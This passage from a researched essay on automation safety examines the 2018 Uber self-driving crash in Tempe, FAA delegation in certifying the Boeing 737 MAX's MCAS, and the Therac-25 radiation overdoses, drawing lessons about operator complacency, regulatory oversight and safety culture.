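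Training is promising for similar reasons. People who have seen an automated system fail during training use it differently afterwards. Similarly, participants in the 1993 experiments stayed more alert when the automation's reliability changed. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included training with failures, so well-prepared operators may do better than the results suggest. Making a working system less reliable to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because, as Bainbridge warned, they would stop trusting it. Practising failures on a simulator avoids that problem but cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of.

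Giving supervisors fewer competing tasks has the clearest experimental support, but it costs money. Uber gave its supervisors more competing tasks in 2017, a few months before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving software in modified Volvo XC90s on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was unhurt.

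The most complete account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
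|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
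| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman steadily crossing the road, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure, so this was a design flaw in the strict sense.

Uber's designers had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. They worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so when a situation called for hard braking, the software waited one second. During that second it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator. The car then braked if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, without braking hard to make the impact less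 severe. In Tempe the one-second wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

The late recognition probably mattered more than the one-second wait, which has attracted much of the attention. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber capped both the braking force and how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph within both caps, or to about 18 mph without the cap on build-up.

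The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly. Uber had resolved the conflict between the systems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

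### The operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave the driver both jobs, which let it run more cars. The second person's main job was to record events, but they could also have spotted a hazard, and their presence made it harder for the driver to watch television at work.

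Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, 34% of the time. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

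The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate looks cautious, because the board seems to have subtracted the full stopping time without allowing for the extra time a braking car takes to reach the person in front of it. The car was leaving a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually scan the far lanes. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight, the street lights were on, and she was in the next lane. Vasquez needed only to see a person in the road and brake, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

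### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell ...". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with an operator inside.

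Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. The county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County reviewed the case because of a possible conflict of interest in Maricopa County. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, that attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

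The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. That doubt would be a good defence for an operator who was watching the road and reacted too late, but it is a weaker one for Vasquez, who had several seconds and spent most of them looking down.

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that description excuses her more than the experiments justify. Participants in the 1993 experiments missed failures while doing other work assigned by the researchers, whereas Vasquez was streaming a show against Uber's rules. She started the stream before the car reached a public road, so fatigue from long monitoring cannot explain why she started it. Complacency may explain why it felt safe, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She was still to blame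 by the test used for the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a fair chance to know better and to act on it.

That does little to excuse Uber, because a company that employs hundreds of operators has to plan for what some of them will do. Uber employed 254 in Tempe alone. It used motorised dummies to train them to look out for jaywalkers, but the software it was testing could not anticipate jaywalkers, so that hazard was left largely to the operators. An operator who looks away a third of the time provides no protection during that time. The risk of inattention was also publicly known. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida in which a driver had relied too heavily on partial automation, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers.

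Uber also had evidence from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because the cars had a camera pointing at the driver but supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever looked at the recordings of Vasquez. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for at least three seconds on seven occasions, so such a camera would probably have gone off more than once before the car reached Herzberg.

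## How certification and delegated oversight miss design flaws

Uber needed no approval for the software that drove its test car in Tempe, but Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX until the FAA had certified that the design met the safety rules. Certification took almost five years, from June 2012 to March 2017, and the approved design included the version of MCAS that later brought down two aircraft.

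### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA does not examine the whole of an airliner's design, and it doesn't have the staff to do so. It first agrees with the manufacturer which rules apply. The manufacturer then submits certification plans, which propose how it will show that it meets each rule, for example by analysis, simulation or flight tests. If a feature is new, or the rules do not quite fit it, the two sides negotiate in a document called an issue paper, and they must close every issue paper before the FAA grants the certificate. Finally, someone must review the evidence and find that it satisfies the rule. The FAA's own engineers make some of these findings. Under a practice called delegation, the FAA authorises employees of the manufacturer to make the rest on its behalf, and it checks their work through audits and interviews.

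Regulators have good reasons to delegate certification work. The people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones who built it, and most of the world's aviation authorities rely on such people too. Delegation also saves money. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

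After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The FAA office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes.

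The FAA at first let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, which the reviewers thought was already unusual, and it delegated more as the project went on. By 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Where Boeing's employees both accepted the plan and made the finding, they decided how compliance would be tested and whether the design had passed.

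The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved enough to judge the work independently, but that the regulator had not been involved enough with MCAS.

One calculation shows how much the choice of method can matter. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as major in ordinary flight, but as hazardous in a rarely used part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the aircraft can fly. The limit for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing's analysis took credit for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope at the time, so the system itself had to achieve only:

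10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour

That is one failure in 10,000 hours. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from flight-testing guidance, and the reviewers considered it unsuitable for this purpose. They also found no certification document detailing which parts of the FAA's guidance Boeing was using.

Boeing also benefited from the age of the 737. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer only has to show that the parts it changes, and any parts those changes affect, meet current standards. It can also ask to use an older standard if the current one would add little safety or be impractical.

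Airliners newly certified since 1982 have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing asked the FAA not to require one for the MAX's crew alerts, and the FAA accepted its argument that installing the system would be impractical and too expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought that such a system might have reduced the confusion on both accident flights. The technical reviewers found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule worked well only for separate changes and poorly for the way changes add up and interact.

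### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA always knew that MCAS existed, but few of its staff knew what it could do. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. They warned in their minutes that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee delegated to represent the FAA agreed with this plan. The House committee has no evidence that this employee told the agency.

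The bigger gap in oversight opened in March 2016, when Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA pilots who test-flew the MAX that summer knew about the change, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its significance (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*).

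Boeing never updated the 737 MAX certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function of MCAS. It had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before adding that function and did not repeat it, and its table of hazards still gave the old limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal files.

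The technical reviewers believed that FAA engineers who understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the rules did not address. They thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but then delegated that review to Boeing.

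Gates reported that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, about 20 months after the MAX entered service. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood how MCAS worked from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when a second MAX crashed, and the FAA never finished it because managers considered it "overtaken by events".

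Airline pilots knew even less. Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In January 2017, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed the FAA to ask that it also delete MCAS from the table of differences between the MAX and the previous model. In the e-mail, which the House Transportation Committee released, he reminded the agency of the decision to leave MCAS out of the manual and the computer-based training.

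Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because the checklist for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. A manual that described all of an aircraft's software would be unusable, but pilots should be told about software that can take control of the stabiliser from them. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing was also concerned about costs. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and a new flight-control function could have put that at risk. Because Boeing left MCAS out of the draft manual, the FAA board responsible for training did not fully know about it and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

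### Pressure and overruled specialists

Delegated employees act for the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them. Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to survey results a whistleblower gave the House committee. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the inspector general also documented cases in which Boeing's managers pushed for a quick finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review.

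With MCAS, the pressure on delegated employees to sign probably mattered less than the information they did not pass to the FAA. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor readings, the two main features of both crashes, but did not take them to the FAA. Four knew about the simulator test in which a Boeing pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules. Boeing's procedures also discouraged employees from going to the FAA. A delegated employee with a question had to try to settle it within the company first, could contact FAA engineers directly only about narrow technical points, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

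FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists. On the Boeing 787, they did so over a feature that protects the aircraft from lightning. On the MAX, several specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables against fragments from a burst engine, but managers accepted Boeing's design. Managers need to be able to overrule specialists, some of whom will be too cautious, and a few disputes are not enough to tell how often managers were wrong. But distrust was widespread among the FAA's safety staff. In a draft survey of them from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. None of these disputes was about MCAS, probably because so few specialists knew enough about it to object.

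### The risk estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered the change to the manual that told pilots how to respond. It then estimated the remaining risk, and a review board in Seattle saw the result on 11 December. Without a fix to MCAS, the FAA expected about 15 more fatal accidents and over 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft.

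The FAA expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019 and did not intend to let 15 aircraft crash. It therefore had to decide whether the MAX could safely fly until then. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the Seattle office judged urgency from two calculated numbers, the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days and the time until the accumulated risk would reach a set limit.

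The published figures are enough for a rough 90-day estimate. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, so 15.4 accidents, the unrounded figure, imply 1,540 emergencies. The House committee gives the life of the fleet as 30 years. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for that long:

1,540 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.011 emergencies per aircraft per year

About 350 MAXs were flying that winter. At this rate they would have had about 0.9 emergencies in 90 days, with a slightly under 1% chance of a crash. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives a life of 45 years, which would lower the expected number of emergencies to about 0.6. A 1% chance of a crash is high by aviation standards, but officials' decision to accept it for a few months is easier to understand than if they had expected a crash.

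Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 89 days after the board met, so the number of emergencies was close to what the FAA's figures implied, as far as a single case can show. The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If the FAA had assumed that half would fail, the same calculation would have given almost 0.5 expected crashes in 90 days. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault before the board met, one had failed, though neither had the new instructions.

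The FAA's method did not require anyone to check how much its results depended on the assumption about crews. The National Academies found that the agency compared a single best estimate with its limits without fully accounting for the uncertainty, and had no documented independent review of the results. The agency had only one recognised expert in the method, according to *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX*.

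Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying. The agency had believed its instructions to pilots were sufficient, Aerospace America reported. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate, but he defended the reliance on crews because "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual risk assessment process, according to HSToday.

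### Whether the process was at fault

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans objected to it. Sam Graves, their senior member, argued that Congress should base reform on experts' recommendations, not a partisan investigation. He preferred the work of a Special Committee set up by the Department of Transportation, which reported in January 2020. In a statement published by the trade journal AJOT, he called its review unbiased and said it dispelled the idea that the certification system was broken. In another statement in AJOT, he and his colleague Garret Graves stressed that the FAA had followed its process as it stood at the time.

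The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that none of the gaps in its analysis of MCAS had violated a rule, and an FAA draft two months later found no violations either. The House report treats this compliance as the most damning fact, because an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice in five months.

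The House report is more convincing on this point. The technical reviewers, who included FAA staff, reached a similar conclusion in milder language, writing that compliance with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. They also noted that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. That record strongly supports keeping the basic system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system handles a new automatic function on an old design. The dispute had little effect on legislation. Sam Graves and Garret Graves co-sponsored the reform bill that the committee's Democratic leaders introduced on 28 September 2020, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020).

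It is harder to know whether a better-informed FAA would have stopped MCAS. The technical reviewers believed that more involvement by the agency would probably have led to a safer design. But when House investigators asked Bahrami whether the single sensor, the lack of a risk assessment for the redesign and the faulty sensor alert had raised serious red flags for him, he said no, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. Bahrami was not at the FAA for most of the certification, and its engineers might have disagreed with him. Even so, more information does little good if the regulator shares the manufacturer's assumptions about the operator.

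### Cars and medical devices

Under a 1966 law, US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no approval before they sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. A design flaw that no standard covers can therefore reach the road before any regulator has examined it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot driver assistance did too little to keep drivers attentive, more than two years after the agency opened an investigation. Self-certification is easier to defend for cars than for airliners, because one faulty car usually endangers fewer people and a fleet of millions produces evidence quickly.

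Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure that resembles the Changed Product Rule. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a series of small changes can lead to a device very different from any tested in patients. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip implant, which had a metal ball in a metal socket, through this procedure. DePuy recalled about 93,000 of them worldwide in 2010 because too many failed early. Aircraft certification is much more demanding, since a manufacturer must test and analyse what it has changed. But in both systems a company saves time and money by presenting a new product as a version of an old one, and the regulator depends heavily on the company's account of the differences.

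### The 2020 reform and its results

The reform became law on 27 December 2020 as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation, but the FAA now approves the individual employees whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers may not stop those employees from talking to the agency and face fines for interfering with their work. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind it. If that rule had applied to MCAS, the agency would have had to examine the assumed four-second pilot response before letting Boeing approve its own analysis. The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, starting two years after it became law.

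Richards (2021) reports that when the FAA interviewed some of Boeing's delegated employees in the summer of 2021, 35% voiced concerns that their working environment did not support their independence. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that some described pressure, conflicts of interest and difficulty being open with the government. The situation had improved somewhat by 2024. According to The Air Current, an expert panel required by the act credited Boeing with a new management structure that reduced the opportunities for interference.

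The most visible failure since then was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024 a door panel came off a 737 MAX at 16,000 feet because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Senator Chuck Grassley, in a letter to the FAA, called it another safety failure under the agency's watch. The inspector general reported in October 2024 that the FAA's methods for identifying and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective. The accident is evidence of weak oversight of Boeing's factories, but it doesn't show much about whether the FAA has become better at finding design flaws.

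In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. In September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a colleague with delegated authority to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged not to meet the standards. Later that month it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some of its new aircraft, in alternating weeks with the FAA. The agency had taken that task away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The proposed fine suggests that employees with delegated authority still faced pressure, but also that the FAA was now prepared to punish it.

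Two further versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, are a better test of design approval. Both missed the deadline for modern crew alerts, but in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. A problem then emerged with the engine anti-ice system. If pilots left it on for more than about five minutes in dry air, it could overheat the engine's inlet and cause parts to break off. In 2023 the FAA told pilots of existing MAXs to switch it off in time, and Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service with the same flaw. The exemption would again have relied on pilots to make up for a design flaw, by remembering to switch the system off. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after the door-panel accident and objections in Congress, and agreed to develop a fix first. Neither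 version had been certified by the end of 2025, years later than Boeing had planned.

In 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations about certification and delegation, and the FAA planned to complete the last of them by the end of 2025. Two were still open in June 2026. One is to clarify the procedures for the FAA group that evaluates how crews will operate and train for a new aircraft. The other is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

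## Management, warning reports and safety culture

Users' reports can reveal a design flaw that the regulator missed, provided the maker believes them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six known patients. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told three of the hospitals that the machine could not have given an overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, drawn from lawsuits, letters and government files.

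### The machine and its fault tree

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. The main danger was that the machine would fire a powerful beam with the wrong equipment in its path.

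The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. One programmer had developed the software over several years, partly from code for older machines. The FDA required only that AECL follow the "substantially equivalent" procedure before selling the Therac-25.

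In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. The analysts left out programming errors, arguing that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and justified neither number. The figures apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer, though they look as demanding as the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners. The flaws that AECL later found were in the code.

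Operators had learned to expect trouble from the machine. It often stopped and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work, according to *Medical Devices*, a later retelling of the case. After a fault that the software treated as minor, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported that low dose rates caused about 40 of these interruptions on some days. An operator who was later involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

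### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are estimates.

| Date | Place | Dose and injury | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads; the patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
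| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads; severe hip damage (the patient died of her cancer in November) | Blamed a switch and modified it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown dose; chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads; paralysis, and death five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
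| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in AECL's later test; death three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital had explained how |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86; death in April from complications | Found a second software flaw |

The Marietta patient felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him it could not.

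In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and the display showed "no dose", so the operator pressed P. This happened four more times. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three switches the computer used to determine the turntable's position. The engineers found that one failed switch could give the computer an ambiguous position. They corrected this weakness, and AECL told hospitals that the new design was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report to the FDA, AECL conceded that it could only suspect the cause.

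The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement in safety then made the next overdose harder to recognize. When a Yakima patient developed a striped burn on her hip, the staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. An AECL supervisor sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement.

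In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault, so that the operator could no longer just press P to continue treatment. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to measure the turntable's position, and the regulator and the clinic's lawyer requested one, but AECL did not install it at the time.

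In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and changed it to "e". She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54". The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors and made them read low. She pressed P, as she always did after a pause. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. If AECL had made the change the Canadian regulator wanted, he would probably have received only the first dose.

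Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. An outside firm ruled out an electrical fault, and the hospital started treating patients again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and together they worked until they could produce the fault at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager told them to type quickly.

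### The race condition

The Tyler fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. It happened in these steps:

1. The operator typed "x", filled in the rest of the form and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom. The software marked data entry as complete.
2. One task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
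3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The task adjusting the magnets should have kept checking for edits, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first magnet. It missed the change.
5. A separate task, which controlled the turntable, read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first task finished, found data entry marked as complete and moved on. Nothing in the software compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable.

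The screen now showed an electron treatment and "beam ready", but the beam had its X-ray settings and the filter was out of its path. The fault occurred only when an operator edited quickly, so practised operators were more likely to trigger it. Hager needed some practice before he could type fast enough to cause it.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same error in the Therac-20. His machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students made unusual edits, then ran normally for months. The error was only a nuisance because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. This unusually clean comparison supports Leveson and Turner's view that the decision to rely on software mattered more than the particular coding error.

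On 15 April 1986, AECL sent hospitals its first remedy for the Therac-25, a letter asking them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan, but hospitals kept using it while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of the plan.

The second Yakima overdose came from a different error. During set-up the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed "set" just as the counter returned to zero, with the mirror still in the beam's path. According to an FDA memo, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after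 Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented the accident.

In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use, and the advice remained in effect until August. The final plan added hardware interlocks and the turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. AECL's new safety analysis assumed a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 25,000 times the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong mode if that figure was also hourly.

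### Why nobody connected the cases

US law at the time required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone. Congress's audit office found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Each hospital therefore saw one strange injury and depended on AECL to say whether there had been others. When AECL warned four US users after the Hamilton overdose, it did not mention that a patient had been hurt. At the first meeting of a users' group in 1986, everyone complained about the lack of information, and AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours.

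Leveson and Turner could not determine which errors caused the first three overdoses, though they thought the one in Hamilton probably involved software. They could find nothing about the programmer's background and had to infer how AECL managed its software from letters and testimony. Accounts also differ on when AECL learned of the Marietta injury. Its quality assurance manager wrote that, apart from "some rather odd questions" from Still, the company first heard of it through a lawsuit in March 1986. But the physicist at Tyler reported that AECL had received official notice of the suit in November 1985.

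These gaps make it hard to tell sincere disbelief from concealment. Disbelief explains the technical letters well, because the engineers had tested the machine, found nothing and had a fault tree full of tiny probabilities. It explains less well why AECL reportedly told Hager in March 1986, eight months after the Hamilton accident, that it knew of no overexposures. Some of its staff may have regarded Hamilton as a switch problem they had solved. In either case, the company had no procedure for following up every report, and such a procedure would have brought the first three cases together before anyone in Tyler was hurt.

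Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, generalises from 30 years of accidents involving software. In every one that she investigated or read about, somebody had used a calculated risk to persuade managers that the accident could not happen, and people often kept believing the calculation after the first serious incident. Her sample includes only accidents, so it cannot show how often such calculations are right. But it suggests a rule that would have helped in 1985, that a calculated risk should be rechecked before anyone dismisses a field report that contradicts it.

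### Normalisation of deviance

The Therac-25 operators had stopped treating malfunction messages as warnings because no harm had followed earlier ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

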